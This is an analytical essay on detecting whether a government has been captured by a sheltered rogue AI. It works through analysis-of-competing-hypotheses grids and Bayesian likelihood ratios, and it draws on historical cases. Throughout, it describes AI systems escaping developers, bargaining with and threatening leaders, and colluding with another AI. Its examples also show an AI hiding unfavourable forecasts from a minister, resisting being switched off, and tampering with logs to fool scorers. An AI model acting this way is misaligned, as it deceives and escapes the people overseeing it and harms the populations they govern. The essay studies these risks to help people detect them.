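# Observable signs that a government has been captured by an AI it shelters

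## What it means for a sheltered AI to capture its host

A sheltered AI is an AI system outside its developer's control that a state protects and supplies with computers, power and access to its institutions. The host is the government that shelters it, including the ruler and senior officials who make the decisions. A host would normally do this to gain an advantage over its rivals. The danger is that the government goes on issuing decrees and receiving ambassadors while the AI decides what the decrees contain. Political scientists use "capture" to describe a regulator that comes to serve the industry it regulates. Here the term describes a government that comes to serve the AI it shelters.

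As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state sheltering an AI in this sense, or of an AI capturing a state. A handful of writers have worked out the scenario in some detail, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) have increasingly been recorded doing things nobody authorised. Anyone judging a real case, whether from a foreign ministry or inside the host government, would first need to know what counts as capture, which is harder to define than it looks.

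### What each side offers

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, but running it takes large numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and people to maintain them. An AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers therefore still needs chips and the means to keep them running, which a government can provide.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman described a deal that an escaped AI could offer the leaders of countries that are behind in AI, such as North Korea, China and Russia. The AI asks for workers and for server farms or robot factories that it will control itself, and in return it offers the technology to catch up. Neither side has much reason to trust the other, so Shulman expects the AI to begin by handing over things whose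 benefit the government can check at once. The AI can also point out that if this government refuses, the leading powers will pull further ahead, or some other government will accept.

Patel objected that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman agreed that one might hope so, but listed arguments the AI could make: that it never agreed to be ruled by the humans who made it, that it bears humanity no particular ill will, and that it would give up little by treating its partners well afterwards. He added that the AI could also make threats, including against the lives of individual leaders. Patel then gave a counterexample to his own objection. Lyndon Johnson spent decades convincing shrewd Southern conservatives that he was on their side, took their favours and money, and did the opposite of what they expected in office.

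The objection still has some force. Shulman's deal would appeal only to a ruler who already expects to lose without it, and his account assumes that great powers distrust one another too much to cooperate on safety. He also told Patel that people resist persuasion a good deal and that propaganda is one tool among several rather than a magic weapon.

### How the balance could shift

At the start the host has most of the leverage, since it owns the buildings and can cut the power. The AI's main protection is that it may have copies elsewhere and other governments to talk to. As ministries come to depend on the AI and it gets control of more machines, cutting the power does more harm to the host and may no longer stop the AI.

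In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein borrows a standard model from the study of war, in which two parties divide a pot of resources. Fighting gives each side a chance at the whole pot, minus what is lost in the fight, so there is always some peaceful split that both would prefer. They fight anyway when they disagree about who would win, or when one of them is growing stronger and cannot commit to keeping the current terms later.

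To illustrate the second problem with invented figures, suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 in a showdown, and the host has an 80% chance of winning one today. The host can expect 70 from a showdown (80 minus the 10 it would lose), so it has no reason to accept a deal worth less. Two years later, the AI is more capable, the host depends on it more, and the host's chance of winning has fallen to 30%. The AI can now expect 60 from a showdown and will not settle for less, which leaves the host at most 40. The AI could promise in advance to stay generous, but nothing would hold it to the promise. A host that foresaw this would shut the AI down in the first year, unless the early gains were large enough to make up for the later loss.

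Goldstein wrote about conflict between humanity at large and AIs of roughly human power. A single host and the AI it shelters are a smaller and more unusual case, but his point that the abilities of AI systems are very hard to measure also applies here. A host may therefore not know whether it is in the first year of the example or the third.

Power may also shift back to the host, which might learn enough from the technology it receives to build a replacement for the AI, or find another supplier. As the host loses leverage, outsiders may lose it too. Shulman expects an AI's allies to become too dangerous to attack quite soon, because better targeting and sensing would strengthen the armed forces they already have.

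### The paranoid ruler

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari points out that generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no emperor fell to a democratic revolution. Where one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire. In his view, an autocrat who brings in an AI takes on a subordinate that is more capable than he is and that he cannot control. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book in which Harari developed the argument, adds that autocrats usually control subordinates through fear and punishment, which do not work on software. In a passage of the book that Newwz Space reposted, Harari describes an AI that gains power by ingratiating itself with "some paranoid Tiberius", without needing to escape from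 a laboratory.

He thinks democracies are harder to capture because an AI would have more people and institutions to overcome. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, he says that an AI in a centralised system has to manipulate only one man, while one that had learned to manipulate an American president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press, large companies and private associations.

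Harari argues from the history of human courtiers and offers no case of an AI doing the same. His claim that a paranoid dictator would be easy to manipulate is also weaker than he makes it sound. Paranoid rulers distrust advisers, and many keep rival security services so that nobody becomes indispensable. Suspicion might make such a ruler easy to turn against his generals but hard to keep as a patron. The protection Harari sees in democracies is also conditional, because courts, legislatures and newspapers check a president only while they form their views separately. They would do that less if they all took their analysis from the same AI.

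### A scenario with many hosts

The most detailed story of sheltering is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It follows Agent-4, a fictional American AI whose goals have diverged from its developer's. By the time the US government orders it shut down, Chinese hackers have stolen a copy with Agent-4's secret help. The Chinese developer then decides to freeze its copy too, but just before that happens, Agent-4 sends its weights to a handful of crypto-mining farms and regional cloud providers around the world. It also releases its weights publicly and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries.

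In its letter, Agent-4 tells the leaders that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It concedes that they should not trust it completely but suggests that they should trust the United States even less. It promises that they will see everything it does and can switch it off at any time. To leaders who seem open to it, Agent-4 also describes how they could use it for personal and political gain.

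More than a dozen governments, including Brazil's and India's, cautiously begin to use Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks, so the scenario does not confine the risk to dictatorships. Agent-4 then secretly helps criminal and terrorist groups, and some of its hosts respond to the disorder by giving it a larger role in policing and cyberdefence. Later, many put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. The United States tries to compete with it by offering other countries a share of its own computing power and access to a safer AI if they open their data centres to inspection.

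Chinese officials ask their country's leading AI to help them judge whether the American tests that found Agent-4 untrustworthy are sound. That AI is already working with Agent-4 and nudges them toward doubting the tests. They need little persuasion because they already suspected the United States of seeking dominance.

The story offers a detailed sequence, from small tasks to weapons, that someone could compare with real events. It is not evidence that a government would accept such an offer or that an AI could exploit a government that did. The group lists stronger AI persuasion and manipulation among its assumptions, so the AI's success at persuasion in the story is not a finding. Most of the story takes place in 2027, which is not the group's median forecast for superhuman AI.

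### What AI agents did in 2026

The nearest real events differ in kind from an AI capturing its host. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026), and OpenAI said it had temporarily lost control and then contained the problem. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, and quotes its later explanation that the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the exercises. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack,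 according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*. Some agents tampered with logs or disguised their commands to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching health spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes the incident but cautions that such agents are not independent actors that have escaped human control. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. By November the idea of a rogue AI was familiar enough that, after a run of outages at American companies and the aviation regulator, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* traces the outages to a router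 installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

The incidents show that present agents can obtain access nobody gave them, organise without permission and hide what they have done. An AI looking for a host would need to do all of these. The incidents do not show an AI keeping itself running for long beyond its developer's reach, pursuing aims that extend past its current task, or bargaining with a government. No state offered an AI shelter in any of them.

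### Four relations between a government and its AI

Governments already rely on software they do not fully understand, and most of this reliance has nothing to do with capture. Four terms distinguish the cases, and a hypothetical energy ministry in a country that has sheltered an AI for several years can illustrate all four.

*Use* means that the host sets the aims and can change or stop what the AI does. In the first winter, the minister asks the AI to plan the country's gas purchases, and it gives her three plans. She rejects the cheapest because it depends on a hostile neighbour, and has her own staff rework another.

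*Reliance* means that the host still sets the aims but could not do the work without the AI. By the second winter, the AI balances the electricity grid from second to second, and the engineers who used to do it have retired. The minister still decides who gets power first in a shortage, and when she changes the order, the change takes effect within the hour. But switching the AI off would cause a blackout.

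*Steering* means that the AI shapes the host's decisions toward its own aims, by persuasion, selected information or pressure. Suppose the AI aims to get more electricity for its servers. The energy minister asks it where to build the next power station. It runs forty forecasts of demand and shows her only the six in which the best site is the one beside its data centre. She approves that site. Every figure she saw was correct, and an engineer who found the other thirty-four forecasts could still persuade her to cancel the project.

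*Capture* means that when the AI's aims conflict with the host's settled aims on important matters, the AI's regularly prevail and the host cannot reverse this. For example, in the third winter there is too little power for both homes and the AI's servers. The cabinet's rule for decades has been to power homes first, but the servers stay on and whole districts go dark. The minister orders the servers cut off, and the AI warns that this would bring down the grid. Nobody left in the ministry can check the warning, and the cabinet withdraws her order. The same thing happens in February and again the following year. A plan to rebuild the old manual control room disappears from a budget that the AI drafts.

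A power cut in one district would prove very little. Every government sometimes gives way to a creditor, an ally or a forceful adviser, and incompetence or corruption can also leave people without heat. The definition therefore requires a pattern that the host cannot undo, on matters it cares about.

The four relations also differ in kind, not just in degree. A ministry can rely completely on an AI that does exactly as it is told, and an AI can steer an official who consults it only once a month. Capture does not require anyone to be fooled. The cabinet in the example may fully understand its position and still be unable to escape it.

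### Who signs and who decides

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and effective control is the ability to enforce that decision when someone resists it. In the third winter the minister still has all the formal authority she had in the first. Her signature is valid, the cabinet meets, and foreign diplomats address their letters to her, but she can no longer have the servers turned off.

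The manipulated emperors Harari describes kept their throne and title but lost their power. Shulman describes a more modern version, in which the people in charge keep getting reassuring reports after the software meant to restrain the AI has stopped doing so. They may find out only when a largely automated army doesn't carry out their order.

A government can also hand over formal authority while keeping effective control. A parliament might pass a law letting the AI allocate electricity without asking anyone, which would look alarming from abroad, while engineers at the main substation keep a manual switch and practise using it every month. Laws, decrees and appointments are the easiest things for an outsider to see, but they mostly record formal authority. Effective control becomes visible when the host and the AI disagree and one of them tries to insist.

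### The ruler who has been convinced

Suppose the country's president talks with the AI every night for a year and comes to believe that powering its servers matters more than heating homes. Nobody has threatened him, and he would say the same in private.

"Aims" can't mean whatever the host wants at the moment. If it did, an AI that persuaded perfectly could never capture anybody, because persuasion would remove the conflict that capture requires. But it would also be odd to count every change of mind an AI causes as capture, since governments keep advisers partly to have their minds changed.

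A host's settled aims are the ones it held before the AI had influence over it and had made sacrifices for, in budgets, laws or wars. Later changes to those aims also count as settled if the host made them after hearing the opposing case from people the AI did not choose or brief. A president who closes coal plants because the AI's cost figures are right, and his own engineers confirm them, still has his old aim of cheap heat and has found a better way to provide it. If he drops the homes-first rule after hearing only from the AI, his settled aims have not changed under this definition. They still conflict with the AI's aims, which he is now following.

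Capture also requires that the host be unable to reverse the outcome. Even if an order to shut off the servers would work, the president will not give it unless he learns something that changes his mind. A host therefore counts as unable to reverse a policy when the AI controls the information on which a reversal would depend. If a general, a newspaper or a relative can still give the president the other side of the case, or if his cabinet can overrule him, the AI is steering him but has not captured the government.

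A weakness of this reading is that aims change for good reasons as well as bad ones. After ten years, the "aims before the AI" may belong to a cabinet whose members are mostly dead or retired. It isn't obvious that what an official believed a decade ago should count as his real view more than what he believes now. The definition works best in the first years, when people still remember what the government used to want and can check their memories against documents.

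### The host that wants what the AI wants

Suppose a government has wanted to weaken a neighbour for thirty years, the AI it shelters wants the same thing, and the government approves every proposal the AI makes. This is not capture under the definition, even though it looks like total obedience from outside, because capture depends on who prevails when the two conflict, and so far they have not conflicted.

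Agreement between a host and its AI on this year's plans is not very reassuring, because they may still disagree about nearly everything those plans lead to. Both may want new data centres, the host for its army and the AI for itself, and not discover the difference until there is a shortage. The host's "settled aims" therefore have to include more than its current projects. They must also cover how it ranks things that nobody has yet put at stake, including its own survival in office, the safety of its population, and its freedom to switch the AI off. If a host agrees with the AI on current plans, whether it is using the AI or is in a much worse position depends on whether it would win a dispute over the off switch. The two cases look the same until that dispute begins.

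The peoples who joined the Spanish against the Aztecs were in a somewhat similar position. Shulman mentioned them to Patel to show how a small force with better weapons can gather allies, who in that war made up the overwhelming majority of the army. Both they and the Spanish wanted to end the Aztec empire, and during the campaign an observer could reasonably have said that they were using the Spanish to defeat an old enemy. After the conquest, the Spanish gradually subjugated them too.

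## Other explanations of the same signs, and how to weigh them

A sign of capture is an event or pattern that is more likely if the AI has captured its host government than if it has not, but it can still have other causes. Governments reversed old policies, dismissed suspicious officials and cut staff long before they had AI, and a government that shelters an AI will keep doing these things for the usual reasons.

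The same signs have four main explanations other than capture. The host government may be willingly using a good tool. It may rely on the AI without being steered by it. The ruler may be gathering power and using the AI as an instrument or an excuse. Or other people, such as a political faction, a company or a foreign state, may be acting through the AI. All four can look like capture from outside, but each would produce some signs that capture would not.

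### A good tool, willingly used

If the finance ministry accepts 97 of every 100 recommendations that the AI makes on tax collection, the ministry may be captured, or the AI may be an excellent adviser. The two cases differ in how officials respond to bad advice. Officials who are using a tool trust it less after it fails, and less in fields where its record is poor. They treat the AI's requests on its own behalf, such as for more chips or wider access to files, much like any department's request for a bigger budget. A captured government would keep accepting the AI's recommendations after failures, above all on matters that affect the AI's own position.

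If the host is getting what it wanted, tax revenue should also rise by the ministry's old measures, and people who don't get their figures from the AI should be able to confirm the rise. Good results can't rule out capture, though, because the escaped AI that Shulman describes would also start by being useful.

### Reliance without steering

A host that depends on an AI can be harmed even if the AI seeks nothing for itself. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. The study also found that operators check an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful, and gradually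 hand over authority they never meant to give.

The study includes an invented borderline case of capture. A defence ministry puts an AI in charge of military supplies, and it pursues efficiency targets so hard that it starts making purchases the commanders did not intend. When questioned, it gives plausible reasons. After six months nobody can override it without disrupting operations, and when fighting starts, forward positions run short. The AI is only trying to succeed at its task. The ministry is merely reliant on the AI, rather than captured, if it can still change the AI's behaviour by rewriting the targets.

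If a government merely relies on the AI, the resulting damage should not consistently benefit anyone. One error leaves the AI's own data centre short of power and the next gives it too much. Plans for a manual backup move slowly because they are expensive, but they fare no worse than other expensive plans. If the AI has captured the government, the errors would tend to favour the AI, and projects that would let the government manage without it would fail unusually often. An observer can also compare the government with one that depends just as heavily on an ordinary contractor. If both have lost their engineers and neither can switch supplier, these problems are little evidence of capture.

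### A ruler gathering power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group or even one person could use very advanced AI to seize a state. Its starting point is that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler who replaces them with AI systems loyal only to him no longer needs their cooperation.

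In one of the report's illustrations, a popular president announces that AI will be used in every part of the executive branch. He demands that it put his directives first and check their legality only minimally. Officials resign and the press protests, but he goes ahead and replaces the staff. A diplomat there would report that critics of the AI were leaving, that the ministries were emptying, and perhaps that policy had changed abruptly, even though a human was firmly in charge.

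The AI can also serve as an excuse. A president who has wanted to cut fuel subsidies for years can announce that the AI found no alternative. A president who uses the AI this way will tend to blame it for unpopular decisions and take credit for popular ones.

A ruler who is using the AI this way removes his rivals, including those who like the AI, and keeps loyal relatives who strongly dislike it. His security and his family's money do not suffer. If the AI asks for something that would weaken him, such as control over the palace guard's communications, he refuses and the refusal holds, whereas a captured ruler would lose such disputes.

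Forethought's argument applies less neatly to a sheltered AI. The report mostly concerns AI whose masters have made it loyal, while a ruler who takes in a fugitive system did not train it and cannot be sure whom it serves. But Forethought also allows that people might stage a coup with an AI that is deceiving them, and that the coup might work until the AI took power for itself. A ruler could therefore be using the AI in the second year of sheltering it and be its captive by the fourth, so any judgement about whether he has been captured should state when it applies.

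### People acting through the AI

The host may also have lost control to other humans. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" for an AI that appears to serve an institution while it advances someone else's interests. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely beneficiary, but also mentions government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. A company head could order AI systems that already obey him to build the same loyalty into their successors, until one of those successors is running an army. Forethought concedes that this would be hard to do unnoticed to a prominent system today, because it would take a lot of technical work, but expects it to become easier once AI does most of the research.

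A faction can use an AI it didn't build. In another Forethought illustration, most of the armed forces take advice from the same AI system. A handful of officers with access to the most advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone that their coup already has broad military support, and opposition collapses. An observer who saw only the advice and its effects might conclude that the AI had taken sides.

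*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines two dangers from AI that developers run only internally. A system could covertly pursue its own goals while gathering resources, or a company could use its internal AI to build up power without the public or the government noticing. A foreign government dealing with either one could have trouble telling them apart. A developer or foreign intelligence service that wanted to control a host government might even build a secret loyalty into an AI and then let it "escape" there. Nobody has reported such a case, but the AI's good behaviour would not rule it out.

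If a human faction or company is behind the signs, its members benefit. Contracts, appointments or concessions on a disputed border keep going to the same group, and its members prepare for decisions before the government announces them. The pattern changes if they quarrel, lose their access or go to prison. If an AI has captured the government, its position continues to improve even if the people who benefit change. This difference affects how the government can respond, since it can arrest a faction or expel a company, but neither step would do much about an AI pursuing its own aims.

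### Marking each sign against every explanation

People who suspect something tend to collect facts that fit the suspicion. Heuer (1999) proposed a procedure to correct this, called analysis of competing hypotheses, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes Heuer's work as still widely influential.

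The book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells analysts to begin by listing every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who think differently from one another. They then draw a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. They work across one row at a time, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation, before they judge any explanation as a whole. Evidence that fits every explanation gets little weight. Heuer compares it to a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness. When the analysts then judge each explanation, they look mainly for evidence against it, because they could find many facts in favour of almost any explanation.

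A grid for a sheltered AI might look like this. The entries are judgements about a typical case, and an analyst who knew the country might change some of them.

| Sign | Capture | Good tool | Reliance | Ruler gathering power | People acting through the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy turns against the host's long-held interests | Fits | Counts against | Counts against | Fits if he gains | Fits if they gain |
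| Removal of officials who distrusted the AI | Fits | Counts against | Neutral | Fits if they were his rivals | Fits |
| Shrinking human roles in decisions | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Host tries to refuse the AI and cannot | Fits | Counts strongly against | Fits only if refusing would stop a vital service | Counts strongly against | Fits |

Shrinking human roles are the fever here. They may matter a great deal for other reasons, but they don't help to choose between the columns. A failed attempt to refuse the AI does much more, because it is hard to square with a willing user or with a ruler who is really in command. (A host that never tries to refuse is a different and more ambiguous case.)

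Nothing in the last column counts against people acting through the AI, so an observer could see all four signs and still not know whether the government had lost control to the AI or to a company using it. The grid needs another row to record who has gained and whether their gains stopped when they lost access to the AI.

Heuer also distinguishes an explanation that the evidence has disproved from one it has failed to prove. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons soon, and India then tested them. Heuer thinks the analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations that India was trying to hide. An observer who finds no evidence of capture should likewise ask whether they could expect to see signs of a capture that was being hidden.

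Experiments have given little support to Heuer's procedure, which he called effective and proven. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence*, had 227 people judge how likely two explanations were in each of six cases. Those who used the procedure did no better than those who used no technique, and they gave weight to evidence that did not help to tell the explanations apart. The grid is still useful for making sure that nobody forgets the company or the ambitious president, but it's a poor way to decide how likely each explanation is.

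One reason is that the grid leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that the procedure departs from the rules of probability when the explanations start out far from equally likely. That is a serious problem here. People look for these four signs because capture would produce them, so capture has no marks against it in the table. If an analyst just counted the marks, capture would tie for first place in every country that showed all four signs, however rare capture was.

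### How far one sign should move the estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a starting estimate, called the prior, with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If the prior is a 2% chance that a host is captured, the odds of capture are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it under capture divided by the probability of seeing it without capture. The rule is then a single multiplication:

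*odds of capture after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a host halves the number of analysts in its foreign ministry. An observer thinks a captured host would do this with probability 0.6 and any other host with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2, so the odds of capture double from 1:49 to 2:49. Although the event fits capture well, it raises the probability only from 2% to about 4%.

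Now suppose the president publicly orders one of the AI's data centres to close, and six months later it is still running. The observer thinks this would happen with probability 0.3 in a captured state, since most captured presidents would never give the order, and with probability 0.01 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the odds of capture rise from 1:49 to 30:49, a probability of about 38%.

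The ignored data centre order is less likely under capture than the staff cuts, but it is much stronger evidence of capture because it rarely happens otherwise. If 1,000 governments each sheltered an AI and 20 of them were captured, the staff cuts would occur in 12 of the captured governments and 294 of the others, so a government that made them would still almost certainly not be captured. The ignored order would occur in 6 captured governments and about 10 others.

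The 0.01 probability of an ignored order without capture is an average across all four rival explanations, which together account for the ten or so false alarms. Suppose that a company or faction is acting through the AI in one in ten of the 980 uncaptured governments, and that 6% of these would show an ignored order. That comes to about 6 governments, the same as the number of captured governments that would show one. An ignored order would then raise the probability of each of these two explanations to about 38%, and the observer would next need to find out who was benefiting.

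The rule also applies to signs that do not appear. If a president in this imaginary world never has a shutdown order ignored, the estimate falls only from 2% to about 1.4%, because 70% of captured governments would not show that sign either. Multiplying the ratios for several signs takes more care, because one event can cause two signs.

All the probabilities in these examples are invented. The smallest one usually matters most, because dividing by it produces the large ratio. If an ignored order occurs without capture in 3% of cases rather than 1%, the ratio drops from 30 to 10 and the final estimate from 38% to 17%. This is why it is worth finding the base rate, meaning how often something happens in comparable governments that shelter no AI. Historians and political scientists can count how often presidents announce closures that never take place, even though nobody can count captured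 governments.

### Where a starting estimate could come from

No state is known to have sheltered an AI, so the prior can't come from a record of such cases. One substitute is the rate of successful coups, which are a roughly similar kind of event. Forethought counts more than 200 between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other elites took power by force or the threat of it. If about 140 independent states existed in an average year, the chance of a successful coup was a little over 2% per country per year. Over five years the chance is about 11%, so an estimate has to specify the period it covers.

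Coups aren't a close match for capture by an AI, because they are usually visible, while capture could leave the same president in office. The governments that would shelter an AI would probably include some that are already desperate or under one man's control, so they aren't a random sample. None of the plotters in Forethought's count had the abilities that people fear in an advanced AI.

Another approach is to break capture into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI's aims conflict with the host's on important matters. If they do, there is a 40% chance that the AI tries to get its way against the host. If it tries, there is a 40% chance that it regularly succeeds, and if it succeeds, a 25% chance that the host cannot reverse the result. Multiplying the four gives 2%. Somebody a little more worried might choose 70%, 60%, 60% and 40%, which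 gives about 10%, and somebody less worried might choose 30%, 30%, 30% and 20%, which gives about 0.5%. None of these estimates is unreasonable, but the highest result is almost twenty times the lowest.

Asking specialists would not settle whether a particular government has been captured. Bollinger and colleagues report that experts range from considering a loss of control of AI within the next several years implausible to considering it a serious possibility. Whether such a loss will happen is also a broader question than whether one government has been captured.

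An honest estimate covers the whole range of priors. From a prior of 0.5%, the ignored closure order leads to a 13% chance of capture, and from a prior of 10% it leads to 77%. For the foreign ministry's staff cuts, the same priors give 1% and 18%. A minister who hears only "38%" might think the figure came from evidence, when a large part of it came from the starting guess. If he sees the range, he can tell that the ignored order is alarming on any of these priors and that the staff cuts mean little on most of them. He still has to decide how sure he needs to be before he acts.

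### Writing it down beforehand

Before looking for signs of capture, an observer should record what the government was like, ideally before the AI arrived. The record should include which interests the government had made sacrifices for, who held the important posts and what they thought of the AI, how many people had to approve a major decision, and how often officials rejected their advisers' recommendations. Without such a record, it is easy to remember the old government as more consistent than it was, and so to see every change as a break with the past.

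A record also exposes the observer's own assumptions. In the chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer warns that conclusions can depend on what analysts assume about another country's national interest and how things are usually done there. A foreign analyst who is sure that a country would never give up a certain island may see a decision to do so in the AI's third year as strong evidence of capture. That evidence is much weaker if the country's diplomats had quietly offered the island twice in the previous decade.

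Predictions belong in the same file, with dates and probabilities. An analyst might write that the host has an 80% chance of turning down at least one large request from the AI in the next year if it is using the AI as a tool, and a 20% chance if the AI has captured it. The analyst would also make predictions for the cases where the president is using the AI against his rivals or a company is behind it. Heuer recommends deciding in advance which events would change one's mind, because this makes it harder to explain them away later.

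Listing the signs in advance also guards against finding some merely by looking for enough of them. Suppose an analyst watches for twenty independent events, each with a 5% chance of happening in an ordinary government in a given year. There is a 64% chance that at least one will happen in any year without any AI involvement. An analyst who notices one such event and only then decides that it is a sign of capture has learned almost nothing. If the event was on the list from the beginning, the analyst can weigh it properly alongside the nineteen that did not happen.

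An official inside the host government should keep a dated copy somewhere the AI cannot edit it, which may mean paper.

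## Policy turns against the regime's interests

An observer's record from before the AI arrived becomes useful when the host government does something it would once have refused to do. Suppose a government that has defended a border province for thirty years hands it to a neighbour, and within a year the AI has a data centre there. This may be a sign of capture, though rulers have also given up provinces for money, for peace, or because they were losing a war.

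To tell whether policy has turned against the regime's interests, an observer has to establish what the regime wanted before it took in the AI, when the policy changed, who lost and gained, and whether the change has an ordinary cause. "Regime" here means the ruler and the people whose support keeps him in office. Its interests can differ a good deal from the country's.

### What the regime wanted

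A policy can be terrible for a country and still serve the regime's interests. For example, a ruler who depends on the army to stay in power may close schools to pay it. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors explain such choices with selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A leader with a small coalition can keep it loyal with private rewards such as money, jobs and import licences. A leader who needs millions of voters could give each of them very little that way, so he does better to spend on things everyone can use, such as roads.

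An observer can use the theory to describe a turn against the regime. For example, a ruler might need the support of 2,000 officers, officials and businessmen and spend $400 million a year on them, or $200,000 each. If he moves half the money to a data centre for the AI, each supporter gets only $100,000, and a rival could promise to restore the rest by cancelling the project.

The supporters might stay anyway. If 100,000 people could fill those 2,000 places, then in the simplest version of the theory, someone who helps the rival has about a 2% chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. A ruler in this position can therefore pay supporters less than a rival offers and survive. But this ruler had been paying them more than he needed to as a margin of safety, and he has now given up half of that margin.

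A sheltered AI can change how many supporters a ruler needs. If it runs the drones and the censorship office, he may be able to do without half his officers, and Forethought's power-gathering ruler would then cut their pay. A pay cut made while the officers could still overthrow him needs some other explanation, because it puts his rule at risk.

The observer's list of the regime's interests should also include territory and alliances, and it should rank the interests by how much the regime valued them before the suspected capture. The best guide to that ranking is what the regime has sacrificed for each interest, such as by fighting two wars over a province or refusing a large sum for it. Most rulers would still give up a province to stay in power, so surrendering one to end a mutiny would fit the old ranking and would not suggest capture.

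### Dating the turn and counting ordinary ones

A government may announce a decision months after making it. If its diplomats were drafting the surrender of a province before the AI had any access to the government, the AI did not start the process, though it may have affected the terms. Troop movements, budgets and the travel of senior officials can help date the decision. The observer can then list what else changed shortly before the decision, such as the ruler, his supporters, the price of oil or the course of a war.

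A new leader is one of the most common reasons for a new policy. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that leaders may change policy when they represent different parts of society from their predecessors. They expect democracies to be more consistent, because their ways of choosing leaders and making policy give a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change it. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, apply the same idea to votes in the United Nations General Assembly. In work publicised by Old Dominion University, Bryan Rooney and a co-author found that changes of leader affect UN voting under a wide range of international conditions.

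A change of leader may also affect arms purchases. *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) argues that a country can be expected to order fewer arms from its old suppliers after such a change, partly because the suppliers are less sure what the new leader will do. If a state sheltering an AI dropped its main arms supplier, a foreign ministry would therefore first want to know whether the state had a new ruler.

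UN votes are convenient to study because governments cast them every year, but most have little effect on a regime's interests. Governments change their votes far more readily than they give up territory, so an observer needs to count turns that harm the regime about as much as the one in question. Suppose the observer studies 30 comparable governments over ten years (300 government-years) and finds 12 such turns. Nine came in the 60 government-years that followed a change of ruler and supporters, a rate of 15%. The other three came in the remaining 240, a rate of 1.25%.

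If a captured government would make such a reversal in 20% of years, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3 when a new ruler with new supporters has just taken over, but 16 when the same people are still in charge. These figures are invented, and the second ratio is based on only three reversals, so one more would cut it to 12. The comparison would also be misleading if the AI had brought the new ruler to power, so the observer would need to investigate how the ruler took over.

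A ruler who gives up something his supporters value usually tries to compensate them, and he normally gets something in return. If he gives up a province, for example, and neither the treasury nor the generals who owned land there receive anything, the policy change is harder to explain. Some bargains are secret, so the lack of a visible payment in the first few months is only weak evidence of capture. It is stronger evidence if the promised loan, weapons or protection still hasn't arrived after several years.

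### Two refusals in July 1947

In June 1947 the United States proposed to finance Europe's recovery from the war through what became the Marshall Plan, and Britain and France invited European governments to a conference on it in Paris on 12 July. Two small states, Czechoslovakia and Finland, declined in July after the Soviet Union pressed them to, but their refusals are not equally good evidence of outside control. A sheltered AI may not command an army as Stalin did, so the comparison is about how to interpret a refusal rather than how to force one.

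Czechoslovakia had a clear interest in the Marshall Plan. According to *Czechoslovakia and the Marshall Plan* (Kaplan and Přibík, 1985), the country's politicians and economists had been looking for foreign credits to modernise industry since the end of the war. In the Soviet account of the meeting that ended Czechoslovakia's participation, Justice Minister Prokop Drtina told Stalin that up to 60% of the country's trade depended on the West, and Foreign Minister Jan Masaryk said that every party in the government had agreed to go to Paris (*Record of I.V. Stalin's Conversation with the Czechoslovak Government Delegation*, 1947).

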